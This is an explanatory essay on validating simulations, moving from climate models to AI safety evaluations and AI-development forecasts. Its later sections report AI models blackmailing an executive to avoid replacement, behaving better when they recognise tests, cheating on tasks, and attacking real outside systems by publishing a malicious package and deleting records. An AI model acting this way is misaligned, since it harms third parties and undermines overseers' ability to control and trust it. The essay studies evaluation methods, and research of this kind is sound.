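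Most researchers tried to smooth the errors away before they could grow. Akio Arakawa, at the University of California, Los Angeles, instead replaced the Jacobian, the operator that describes how moving air carries its own rotation along. He proved that his substitute would keep long runs stable by conserving kinetic energy. Colleagues objected that the real atmosphere doesn't conserve it, because friction turns some of it into heat. In a later comparison with two models that relied on heavy smoothing, only Arakawa's varied irregularly, as real weather does.

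Arakawa's operator approaches the original Jacobian as the grid becomes finer, so Küppers and Lenhard go too far in this case when they conclude that a simulation that imitates the atmosphere well doesn't have to solve the basic equations, even in the limit of an infinitely fine grid. The motion that the Jacobian describes also conserves energy, since friction enters through other terms. A modeller can correct the spring simulation in much the same way. If she computes the new velocity first and uses it to update the position, a run with steps of 0.1 keeps the energy within about 5 percent of its starting value however long it lasts. Both corrections preserve a property of the equations, but there are many ways to divide the equations into steps, and Arakawa chose his because it made long runs possible.

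### The dispute between Frigg and Reiss and Winsberg

Frigg and Reiss think that checking a simulation's results involves only two separate questions. The first is whether the computed solution is close enough to the true one, which they call purely mathematical once someone has decided how close is enough. The second is whether the model represents the target system correctly, which arises equally for models solved by hand. They point out that only the first question arises when mathematicians use computers to study fractals.

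Winsberg replies that scientists often can't answer the two questions separately. They tend to have only weak arguments that a complicated computation is close to the true solution, so they test the equations and the method together by comparing the output with known facts. The equations themselves are often a compromise between what best describes the phenomena and what a computer can handle, and modellers sometimes choose them to cancel errors from the grid. Parameterisation also makes the separation harder. When a modeller halves the size of the boxes, some swirls no longer fit inside one, and she may have to change the eddy viscosity. If she does, the finer run solves slightly different equations, so comparing the two runs isn't a simple convergence check.

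Frigg and Reiss accept much of this as a description of practice, but they think scientists should keep the questions apart where they can, because two mistakes may cancel. Suppose that a real spring has practically no friction, but a modeller believes it has some and writes v′ = −x − 0.1v. If she uses Euler's method with steps of 0.1, the energy the method adds offsets the energy her friction term removes, so her simulated weight swings indefinitely, like the real one. If she cuts the steps to 0.01, the calculation becomes much more accurate, but the simulated spring loses about 60 percent of its energy in ten time units.

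Anyone who checked only whether the first program matched the real spring would have approved it. A convergence check would have exposed its flaw, which supports Frigg and Reiss's advice. But a climate modeller may lack the resources for the equivalent of the second run, which would put her in the position Winsberg describes. Frigg and Reiss concede that this problem is new to modelling. When a model with an exact solution fails to fit the data, its assumptions must be wrong, barring a mistake in the algebra, whereas a failed simulation may have bad assumptions, a bad algorithm or both. They add that extending even a successful simulation to new conditions is risky if nobody knows why it succeeded.

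### Simulating systems that nobody understands well

The spring's modeller could at least consult established physics. Simon's first reply, that people can know the premises without knowing what follows from them, also assumes that the laws are known. He was more interested in whether simulation can help when they aren't. His second reply was that it can, because people rarely want to predict everything about a system. The more detail they are willing to leave out, the easier the system is to simulate, and they need to know only the part of its inner structure that affects what they still want to predict.

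One of his examples is an artificial satellite, which moves under the same laws as the moon because its orbit depends almost entirely on its mass and motion. He also observed that scientists knew a great deal about chemistry before they had a theory of atoms. He remarked that if every level of nature depended on all the details of the level below, the safety of bridges might depend on getting the theory of elementary particles right.

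This explains how people can simulate a system that they only partly understand, but they still have to find out which details they can omit. For example, a model that keeps only the average humidity of a box of air can miss clouds that form in the more humid parts. Israeli and Goldenfeld could test their simplifications of cellular automata against the complete rules, but nobody has the complete rules for an economy. An economist whose model leaves out how banks lend to one another needs evidence from real economies to learn whether the omission matters, however many times she runs the model.

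### What a match with observations can show

Researchers disagree about how much a comparison with observations can establish. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, found that some ecologists considered validation essential while others considered it impossible. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) made the best-known attack on the word "validation" in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*. They were worried about models that governments used to judge whether a site could safely store nuclear waste. The US Department of Energy defined validation as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world", but Oreskes and her colleagues argued that no test could establish this.

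A model that implies the observed data may still be false, since different structures can produce the same behaviour. Similarly, if a colleague has promised to stay at home when it rains, finding her there doesn't prove that it is raining, because she may have stayed in for some other reason. Natural systems are also open, so a model of one may rest on incomplete information. A groundwater model requires values for how easily water passes through the rock at every point, but geologists can drill only so many holes, and conditions may later change in ways the model doesn't include.

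Modellers usually fill such gaps by *calibration*, adjusting the unknown numbers until the output fits the measurements. In a simple model of steady flow between two lakes, the water table depends only on the ratio of how much rain soaks in to how easily the rock lets water through. Doubling both leaves every water level unchanged, so measurements of the levels can't distinguish the two versions. But water moves twice as fast in the doubled version, so contaminated water would reach a well in half the time.

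A common precaution is to calibrate a model on half of the data and test it on the other half. Oreskes and colleagues argue that the model usually fails this test and that modellers then adjust the numbers again, so the second half becomes part of the calibration too. They prefer to say that observations *confirm* a model to some degree, and recommend describing the fit in plain words such as "good" or "poor".

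Their logical argument applies to all of science, as they acknowledge, so it gives no special reason to distrust simulations. It also has less force against validation that only checks whether a model is good enough for a purpose. Sam doesn't need proof that the weather agency's model is true before he warns people about the heat. The point about open systems is more serious for nuclear waste, because nobody can check ten-thousand-year forecasts against what happened.

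According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Parker complains that modellers often evaluate a simulation by doing little more than putting simulated and observed data side by side. She borrows the idea of a *severe test* from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. By this standard, a result supports a hypothesis only if the simulation would have been unlikely to give that result had the hypothesis been false. Suppose someone wants to know whether a climate model treats clouds correctly. The model's summers are warmer than its winters, as they should be, but that would probably be so even if it treated clouds very badly, so the match is almost no evidence that it treats them correctly. Parker wants modellers to list typical errors and check for each one.

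By her standard, generating a pattern in a simulation is not enough to show what caused it in the world. Some social scientists explain patterns by generating them with *agent-based models*, which simulate many individuals who each follow simple rules. Schelling's model shows that mild preferences for similar neighbors are a possible cause of segregation. But the model would produce the same pattern even if the real cause in some city were landlords who turn certain families away, so the match does not severely test the claim that preferences were responsible. To find the actual cause, investigators need observations that would differ depending on which explanation is true, such as records of how often landlords refused families who wanted to move.

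The pattern may not even come from the rules the modeller has in mind. Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues (2009), in *Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling*, classify what can go wrong in developing such a model and suggest how to avoid it. For instance, a programmer has to decide whether simulated people move one at a time or all at once. If she chooses one option for convenience and the pattern disappears when she switches to the other, the preferences alone don't explain the pattern.

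### The part of an observation that no run can supply

Statisticians have a way to write down how far a model is from the world. Kennedy and O’Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001), tried out their method on measurements from a release of radiation at Tomsk in Russia. Their model is

observation = ρη(x,θ) + δ(x) + error.

In a case like Tomsk, x could be a place and θ the unknown amount of material released. The program's output, η(x,θ), is then the fallout it calculates at x for a release of θ. The number ρ rescales this output. The *discrepancy*, δ(x), is the true fallout at x minus the rescaled output when θ has its best value. The last term is the measuring instrument's error. If the program gives 8 units, ρ is 1.1 and δ is 0.7, the true fallout is 1.1 × 8 + 0.7 = 9.5 units. An instrument that reads 9.7 has an error of 0.2.

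Scientists learn only about η by running the program. More runs can't reveal δ, because δ is whatever the program gets wrong. Scientists need measurements to estimate δ, ρ and the typical size of the instrument's error. To find θ, they need both runs and measurements. The runs show how much fallout each possible release would have caused, and the measurements show which of these amounts fits best.

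Even with measurements, it can be impossible to tell a wrong θ from a discrepancy. Suppose that a program computes θx, that ρ is 1, and that perfect measurements between x = 0 and x = 5 always equal 3x. Then θ could be 3 with no discrepancy, or 2 with a discrepancy of x. Both fit the measurements perfectly and predict 12 at x = 4. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O’Hagan calibration model* (2017) reports more generally that the method can give unreasonable values for the unknown parameters, but that its predictions of the physical system are more robust.

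That reassurance is weaker outside the range of the data. Statisticians often represent the discrepancy by a *Gaussian process*, a family of random curves, and *Discrepancy models with GPs* explains this approach for physicists. In a common version, the estimated discrepancy returns to zero far from any measurement. At x = 10, the version with θ = 3 would still predict 30, but the other would predict closer to 20. Neither the data nor more simulation runs would show which is right.

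### How past climate projections fared

Climate projections concern conditions outside the range of the data, since the concentration of carbon dioxide will be higher than any yet measured. Comparing a model with past temperatures isn't always a severe test, because modellers may have used those temperatures to choose its parameters. A better test is to compare old projections with what happened after they were published. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), did this for 17 projections of average global temperature published between 1970 and 2001, using observations up to 2017 at the latest.

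Ten of the 17 were consistent with the observed rate of warming. Four of the others projected too much warming and three too little. But a projection can fail because its authors guessed wrongly about future emissions, even if the physics is right. Hausfather and colleagues therefore also compared the warming with the *forcing*, the change in the earth's energy balance due to greenhouse gases and other influences. They calculated

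3.7 × (change in temperature) / (change in forcing),

where 3.7 watts per square metre is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Suppose a model projected 0.30 °C of warming per decade from an increase in forcing of 0.50. The formula gives about 2.2 °C. If the world then warmed by only 0.20 °C per decade, but the forcing increased by only 0.35, the observations give about 2.1 °C and the model's physics looks fine. (These figures are invented.) On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

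The most famous of these projections came from James Hansen and colleagues at NASA in 1988. The scenario they considered most plausible overestimated later warming by about 54 percent, but its forcing grew 27 percent faster than the real forcing, largely because it assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons, a group of industrial gases. After accounting for that difference, the model itself overestimated warming by roughly 20 percent, which is within the uncertainty. RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, updated in January 2026, gives 0.29 °C per decade since 1984 for this scenario and 0.23 °C for the observations, so the projection was about a quarter too high over that longer period.

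Separating the forcing from the physics also showed that some successes were partly due to luck. Several models from the 1970s assumed that the atmosphere adjusts to extra carbon dioxide at once, without the delay that the oceans cause, so they produced too much warming for a given forcing. They also left out all other greenhouse gases, which made their forcing too low and partly offset the first error. One projection from 1970 had the second-best score of all for temperature but was among the three that failed once the forcing was taken into account.

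The overall record is good evidence that the models represent long-term global warming fairly well. The early projections were especially risky, since many people at the time thought the world had been cooling. But the evidence is weaker than 17 separate successes would be, because three of the projections are scenarios from a single model. Hausfather and colleagues also scored the projections against a forecast of no change, which was easy to beat by the 1990s. And a correct global average is little evidence that a model is right about any particular region.

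In *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations*, Simpson, Shaw and colleagues (2025) reviewed how well climate models reproduce 27 features of recent climate change when given the best estimates of past forcing. They list 10 successes, 7 partial successes (usually the right direction but the wrong size), 6 discrepancies and 4 uncertain cases. The successes include global temperature, water vapour in the air and marine heatwaves. The discrepancies include summer heat in western and central Europe and the humidity of dry regions.

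Some of these verdicts may change. Earlier studies reported that severe winter cold was becoming more common in the northern hemisphere, contrary to the models. Researchers then noticed that the coverage of the observations had changed over time. After correction for this change, both the observations and the models show such cold becoming less common. A match can also be misleading. In one generation of models, only the runs with too much global warming lost as much Arctic sea ice as was observed.

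Models have become harder to judge by global temperature. Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations* reports that the models from around 2020 warm on average about 25 percent faster than the world has since 1970, because some of them respond very strongly to carbon dioxide. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave these "hot" models less weight in its last major report. IntelliNews' *The world is on track to warm 25% more* describes a newer study that questions this, on the grounds that the observed record contains weather as well as climate. Global temperatures drop for a while when cool water spreads across the tropical Pacific for several years, so a model could look too hot just because its simulated Pacific did not follow the same pattern.

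The eastern tropical Pacific has cooled relative to the west since 1979, while most models produce the opposite. In Kennedy and O'Hagan's terms, the disagreement is about how much of this gap belongs to δ, the model discrepancy, and how much is temporary variation, which would need its own term alongside the error. Simpson and colleagues found that only one of 495 simulations had a trend as strong as the average observed one. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation if the models vary as much as the real ocean does. But they may vary too little, and running them again would only give a more precise measure of the models' own variation.

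## Testing AI systems in simulated environments

Climate modellers have to approximate clouds because nobody has a complete description of the atmosphere, whereas an AI developer has a complete description of a trained language model. The model is a neural network, and the developer's files contain its code and all its weights, the numbers that training adjusted. Given an input and a list of random numbers, a person with enough time could work out by hand exactly what the model will write. But nobody can tell by reading the weights whether the model will delete a customer's files to finish a job on time, so developers have to run it to find out.

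Testers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs to an AI model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ different inputs of just ten tokens, and a model working on a large program may read hundreds of thousands of tokens. Testers therefore have to choose which situations to put the model in, and most of those situations are simulated.

The network in such a test is the one that customers will use, not a representation of another system, as a weather program is. Testers intervene on it and observe how it reacts, so by Beisbart's standard they are experimenting on the AI system. Lenski's group likewise experimented on real bacteria, though in flasks unlike anywhere bacteria normally live. The external validity of such an experiment depends on the surroundings.

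An AI model's next action depends on everything it has read and written so far. The world's response depends on that history and on the action, and it becomes part of the history for the next action. In a simulated test, the developer can run the actual model but has to imitate the users, files and websites that would respond to it. One implausible response can affect every later action because it stays in the model's history.

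### How testers build a simulated workplace

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, used simulated scenarios to test whether four models from Anthropic and OpenAI would sabotage safety research when working as research assistants at a leading AI company (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). The institute built each scenario by choosing the purpose of the research (such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself), the activity (such as writing training data), whether the research would change the tested model or another one, and whether the model would work alone or with a user.

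A second language model, the evaluator, read the scenario and wrote the simulated user's messages and the simulated tools' output. If the tested model asked for a list of the files in a folder, the evaluator made one up, since the folder didn't exist. To score the transcripts, another language model checked them for sabotage, using notes on what good and bad work would look like in each scenario.

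The evaluator could also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else, for instance after the tested model remarked that it was probably in a test. The measured rate of such remarks then depends on how one counts the branches. If a conversation has three branches and the model mentions a test only in the first, the rate is zero if only the last branch counts, one if a remark in any branch counts, and one third if one averages over the branches. Souly and colleagues recorded all three rates.

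Without guidance, the evaluator tended to generate suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake output. The team therefore copied the tools and instructions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. They then summarised tasks from records of their own staff using Claude Code and ran the same tasks in the simulation. When models compared a real record with a simulated one, the best model identified the simulated record 62 percent of the time, and most did worse than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

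The sabotage scenarios were still easier to recognise. Better tools can't fully solve this, because the task itself is a clue. To test what a model does with an opportunity for sabotage, researchers have to give it one, and such opportunities are rare in ordinary work.

### Blackmail at a fictional company

The best-known test with a simulated workplace is *Agentic misalignment* (2025), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It gave 16 models from several companies the role of Alex, an AI system that reads and sends email at a fictional firm. Alex learns from the emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to replace Alex that afternoon. In the main version, Alex's instructions include a goal, such as serving American interests, that the firm is abandoning.

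The researchers revised the scenario repeatedly to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. They also removed the harmless options, for example by implying that nobody who could overrule the executive could be reached. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of runs and GPT-4.1 in 80 percent. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, none of the 16 models blackmailed anyone. This comparison is good evidence about what caused the blackmail within the simulation. The 96 percent figure is very weak evidence of how often blackmail would happen in real offices, where these conditions rarely occur together.

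In a further experiment, the researchers asked Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or in real use. They ran this version 500 times.

| What Opus 4 stated | Share of runs | Blackmail rate in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| The scenario is real | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| The scenario is an evaluation | 64.8% | 6.5% |
| Neither | 13.8% | Not reported |

The model may behave better when it thinks someone is testing it, in which case tests would understate the danger. But the researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random, so whatever led the model towards blackmail in some runs might also have led it to write that the scenario was real. Anthropic also warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its action.

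The question itself seems to have made blackmail much less common. Without it, Opus 4 blackmailed in 86 percent of runs when it faced only the threat of replacement. With the question, the percentages correspond to about 59 cases of blackmail in the first row and 21 in the second. Even if all 69 runs in the third row ended in blackmail, the total would be 149 out of 500, or about 30 percent.

A cleaner experiment changes the text given to the model and compares the results. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task designed to elicit cheating, stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The added line probably caused Fable 5.2's drop, since nothing else differed, but peralice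 calls the work tentative and the chart covers a single task.

### Measuring whether models recognise tests

*Evaluation awareness* is an AI system's recognition that it is being tested. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues measured it by showing models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. They scored models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one. The best model scored 0.83, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

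*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer material and 12 models, which scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each family of closed models (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), the newest scored highest.

They also found that the measurement is easy to distort. Every judge, whichever company made it, rated transcripts of real use as more realistic when a Claude model had written them. The identity of the model that wrote a transcript explained about 11 percent of the variation in scores, when it should have explained none. A set of questions chosen to suit one model could also understate another's ability by up to 0.08, more than half the gap between the best and worst of the 12 models.

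Asking a model whether it is being tested gives something like an upper limit on how often it recognises tests, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked probably won't do so unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which Li and colleagues did not check. Reading its reasoning for remarks about tests gives a lower limit, since it may recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) adds that a correct answer afterwards doesn't show whether the model recognised the test during the task.

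With access to the whole network, researchers can use a third method, which is to fit a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the network's internal values, that separates test prompts from real ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that such probes worked in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Researchers could not have found this from the models' answers alone. But a network's internal values can differ between test and real prompts without affecting its answers, so a successful probe doesn't show that a model behaves differently in tests.

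Most recent measurements show evaluation awareness increasing. In June, Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within months. According to thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI stated in November that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to look for cases where awareness of being tested had influenced a choice. It found such cases in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models.

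cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the 43 percent comes with almost no estimate of how the behaviour changed, or even of whether it became better or worse. The objection is fair. A reader who knows only that awareness mattered in 43 percent of transcripts can't tell whether to expect more misbehaviour in real use or less.

### Tests rebuilt from real conversations

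One way to avoid unrealistic scenarios is to use real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), started with ChatGPT users' conversations, with personal details removed. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then checked the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The rate of each kind was a forecast of its rate after release, which OpenAI could later compare with the actual rate.

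The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. In 13 cases, the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half, and the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of them. OpenAI's usual test, a collection of prompts that had caused trouble before, predicted 7 correctly.

The forecasts of exact rates were less impressive. On the measure the team had chosen in advance, they were no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. Many of the rates had changed little, which made that assumption hard to beat. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

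To find out why, the team ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, so the team could check the results against a known answer. The simulated rates differed from the real ones, and this mismatch accounted for most of the largest errors. The researchers suspect that the software they used to generate replies differed from the software that served customers. They estimate that if the simulated setting had matched the real one, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

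GPT-5.2 classified the simulated conversations as tests about as often as real conversations (5.12 percent compared with 5.38 percent). For every group of traditional tests, it classified at least 98.9 percent of transcripts as tests.

Replies that depend on tools are harder to simulate. An unreleased model can't safely work on live systems, since it might cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues used another language model to imitate the tools in recorded sessions of OpenAI staff using Codex, the company's programming assistant. At first, a judge shown a real and a simulated continuation mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6 percent of the time. The team then gave the imitating model the original record, a copy of the code as it was then, past tool outputs and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5 percent, about what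 guessing would produce.

Rebuilt conversations cover only situations that already occur. They can't show what a model would do with powers that nobody has yet given it, so they don't replace invented scenarios like the ones about sabotage.

Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use, contrary to expectation. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published on 3 November. They compared how well six models respected warnings in a safety test and in roughly similar cases from real use of Codex. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test runs, but in only 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real cases.

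The models' success seems to have depended most on what they thought the test was about. They succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 percent of the time when they inferred that it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material. A model that mistakes a warning for a planted instruction has a reason to ignore it, so it can fail one safety test while trying to pass a different one.

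OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) reports that models with better scores in the test also tended to do better in real use. The test was a reasonable guide to which models would ignore warnings more often, though it poorly predicted how often a given model would do so.

### When the simulation was real

In all these cases, the worry is that a model might recognise a simulation. In 2026 Anthropic discovered the opposite problem, when Claude models that had been told they were in a simulation without internet access were connected to the real internet by a configuration mistake. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three cases in July, and the company later found a fourth. In each, the model was told to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a piece of secret information, but it broke into real systems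 belonging to outsiders.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, downloaded the real company's user data and deleted records. An internal research model concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet, and stopped when it recognised a real company's name. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried to give up, but the command for giving up didn't work.

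Anthropic first thought that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the description they had been given, which would have meant that the fault lay mostly with the description. The company revised this view in September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a test in which separate copies of Mythos 5 were shown each piece of tool output from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79 percent of these outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, only 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions were followed by a clear statement from the model that the system was real.

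The researchers also replayed parts of the transcripts with small changes. When they added signs that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged that the internet might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from 11 percent, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only a flat statement that the connection led to the public internet stopped it from using its original route. A reminder to stay within the task made it stop at once in 90 percent of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 percent if it had taken three turns since reading it.

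Opus 4.7 had realised that its target was a real company, so a false belief about simulation can't explain its attack. It assumed that the company had agreed to take part, and the replays suggest that this assumption mattered more.

| What the researchers added | Only read pages or data | Tried to change data, get past a login or scan the system |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% |
| A record showing a long-established business | 50.0% | 16.7% |
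| A notice on the site forbidding access | 20.8% | 2.1% |
| A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

The AI system uses the description of a test to predict what its actions will do, and the testers use it to decide which precautions they need. In this case, both relied on a description that was false. The testers had left off the usual safeguards against hacking, as is normal in such tests, because the system was not supposed to be able to reach anything outside the test. It could, so they had unintentionally released a system without those safeguards.

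The underlying problem would have remained even if the description had been true. If a model treats harmful acts as acceptable whenever it thinks they are simulated, it is safe only as long as it can tell simulations from reality. Anthropic suspects that its models tend to mistake reality for a simulation when they are unsure, since many of their training environments are simulated.

Anthropic then tried to recreate the incidents in a simulation. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31 percent and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent. In every harmful run, the model expressed the belief that the situation was fake in some way. This time that belief was correct, so the runs can't show what the newer models would do on the real internet. The language model that ran the scenarios was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised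 all three figures. It also wrote the messages from supposed humans, and Anthropic adds that these may have sounded like a language model's writing.

### Language models in place of people

A simulated user changes the kind of inquiry because, although the tested network is real, the user is a model of a person, and nobody has a complete description of a person. This raises the same questions about discrepancy that arise for climate models. Williams and colleagues mostly avoid these questions by using what real users had written and simulating only the next reply. As a result, they can't see how a user would have responded to that reply, and they would miss a harm that builds up over weeks of conversation.

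Some social scientists want to use language models as substitutes for the people who answer surveys. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They then gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer a standard social survey as that person would. People don't always give the same answers twice, so the researchers divided the model's accuracy by the rate at which participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. The average score was 85 percent, which is what the model would get if it matched 68 of a person's 100 answers and that person repeated 80 of them.

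Models given only a person's demographic details did clearly worse. This suggests that much of the information came from the interviews, which the researchers had to conduct with real people. The models were also tested on people who had already been interviewed, with questions much like those used in surveys for decades. The result is therefore weaker evidence about how the same people would react to something new, such as a chatbot that flatters them.

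Averages can also hide large errors. For *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), James Bisbee and colleagues asked ChatGPT to play survey respondents and rate various social groups. The average ratings were close to those in a real American election survey, which might have satisfied a pollster who wanted only the national average. But the simulated answers varied too little, and the relations between people's characteristics and their opinions were often wrong, which would have misled a researcher who wanted to know why people disagree. The same prompt also gave different results three months later.

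In a 2025 review of social simulations that use language models as the simulated people, Larooij and Törnberg found that researchers seldom validate the simulations rigorously and often judge only whether the behaviour seems believable. This is a weak test because language models learn from human writing and are good at producing plausible text, whether or not real people would act that way. Comparison with a famous experiment may not be a severe test either, because the result may be in the model's training data. When segregation appears in one of these simulations, it is also much harder to find out which feature caused it than in Schelling's model, whose rules a reader can inspect and change one at a time.

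In tests of AI systems, a simulated user has to draw out the same behaviour from the system that real users would, but it doesn't have to match any particular person. If a judge can't tell simulated messages from real ones, that is some evidence that the simulation works, but it would be better to compare directly how the system behaves with simulated and real users.

### What testers can infer from a result

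Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage in any of the four models they tested. The scoring model flagged some transcripts, but all the ones that people checked were false alarms. A result like this can't rule out rare misbehaviour. If a model misbehaved in 1 percent of runs, it would have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, chance of completing 300 independent runs without misbehaving. A model that does so therefore probably has a lower rate, but even half a percent would mean 5,000 cases in a million conversations.

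Even that statistical limit applies only to situations like the ones tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3 percent of cases when it could reason before answering, and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1 percent. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it is very confident that nobody will catch it. Running the same scenarios more times would lower the limit without addressing this possibility. Anthropic's own pre-release tests had not indicated misconduct as severe as Mythos 5's, partly because none mixed signs of simulation and reality in a task with no permitted solution.

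A bad result establishes more than a good one, and with fewer runs. If people have confirmed that the scoring is right, a single transcript proves that the network can behave that way, because the test runs the actual network and not a model of it. It does not show how often the conditions for that behaviour occur. Anthropic's blackmail study showed that many models would blackmail someone in a situation designed to bring it about, but the company knew of no such case in real use.

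Bad behaviour by a model that correctly believes it is in a simulation still matters, because the belief may be wrong next time. Suppose a model acts harmfully in 30 percent of the risky tasks it believes are simulated, and mistakes one in 10,000 real risky tasks for a simulation. It would then cause harm in about 3 of every 100,000 real risky tasks from such mistakes. The 30 percent is close to what Anthropic measured for its newer models, but the one-in-10,000 figure is invented. Estimating it would require studying records of real use.

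## Numerical models of AI development

Forecasters who want to know when AI systems will take over AI research describe the industry with a few equations and simulate those. They have nothing comparable to a trained language model, which a developer can run to find out what it does. The best-known forecast of this kind accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario that a small group called the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI companies automate their own research during 2027, and each generation of AI then helps build the next one faster.

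### From task lengths to dates

The 2025 forecast measured capability by *time horizon*, a measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. An AI system has a time horizon of one hour if it succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. (Forecasters also use a stricter version that requires success 80 percent of the time.)

The modeller then needs a rule for how the time horizon grows. Suppose the horizon is one hour today, and AI could replace human programmers once the horizon reaches 1,024 hours, or about half a working year. That takes ten doublings, or 40 months if every doubling takes four months.

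Nobody knows these inputs exactly, so the program draws them at random many times and reports the spread of dates. In a toy version, one coin flip sets whether a doubling takes four months or six, and another determines whether programmers are eight doublings away from replacement or twelve. The four equally likely answers are 32, 48, 48 and 72 months, with a median of 48. Real models draw many more inputs, thousands of times, from ranges that the modellers choose.

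The last ingredient is feedback from AI to the speed of research. Let S be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much capability developers get from a given amount of computing power. A standard rule from the economics of innovation is

growth rate of S = cR / S^β,

where R is research effort, c is a constant, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If AI does part of the research, R grows with S, say as S^α. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(α − β). When α equals β, every doubling takes equally long. When α is smaller, progress slows down, and when it is larger, each doubling takes less time than the one before. A difference of 0.152 makes each doubling 10 percent shorter.

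The project's current program, the AI Futures Model, is more detailed. It tracks *effective compute*, the computing power used in training multiplied by S. Research speed in the model depends on computing power for experiments, on programming, and on "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. In 2025 Epoch AI, another research group, published GATE, a model in which the feedback also runs through the economy. Companies invest in chips and software, and the resulting effective compute determines what share of human tasks AI can do. Automation raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more chips and software.

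GATE's results depend heavily on how well plentiful work of one kind can make up for scarce work of another. Suppose AI multiplies the work done on half of all tasks by 100 and leaves the other half unchanged. If output is the square root of the product of the two amounts, it rises tenfold. If output is their harmonic mean, 2xy/(x + y), it rises only 1.98-fold, and further AI work on the first half could never more than double it. Both formulas belong to the family that GATE uses.

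### When the growth rule decides the answer

The 2025 forecast gave substantial weight to a growth rule in which doublings get shorter. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time, n doublings take

4 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) = 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

| Doublings | Constant four months | Each 10 percent shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 months | 11 months |
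| 10 | 40 months | 26 months |
| 20 | 80 months | 35 months |
| 40 | 160 months | 39 months |

Under the shrinking rule, any number of doublings takes at most 40 months in total, so the starting level hardly matters. If today's time horizon were three and a half seconds instead of an hour, AI would need ten more doublings to replace programmers. Those doublings would add 40 months under the constant rule but only nine under the shrinking one.

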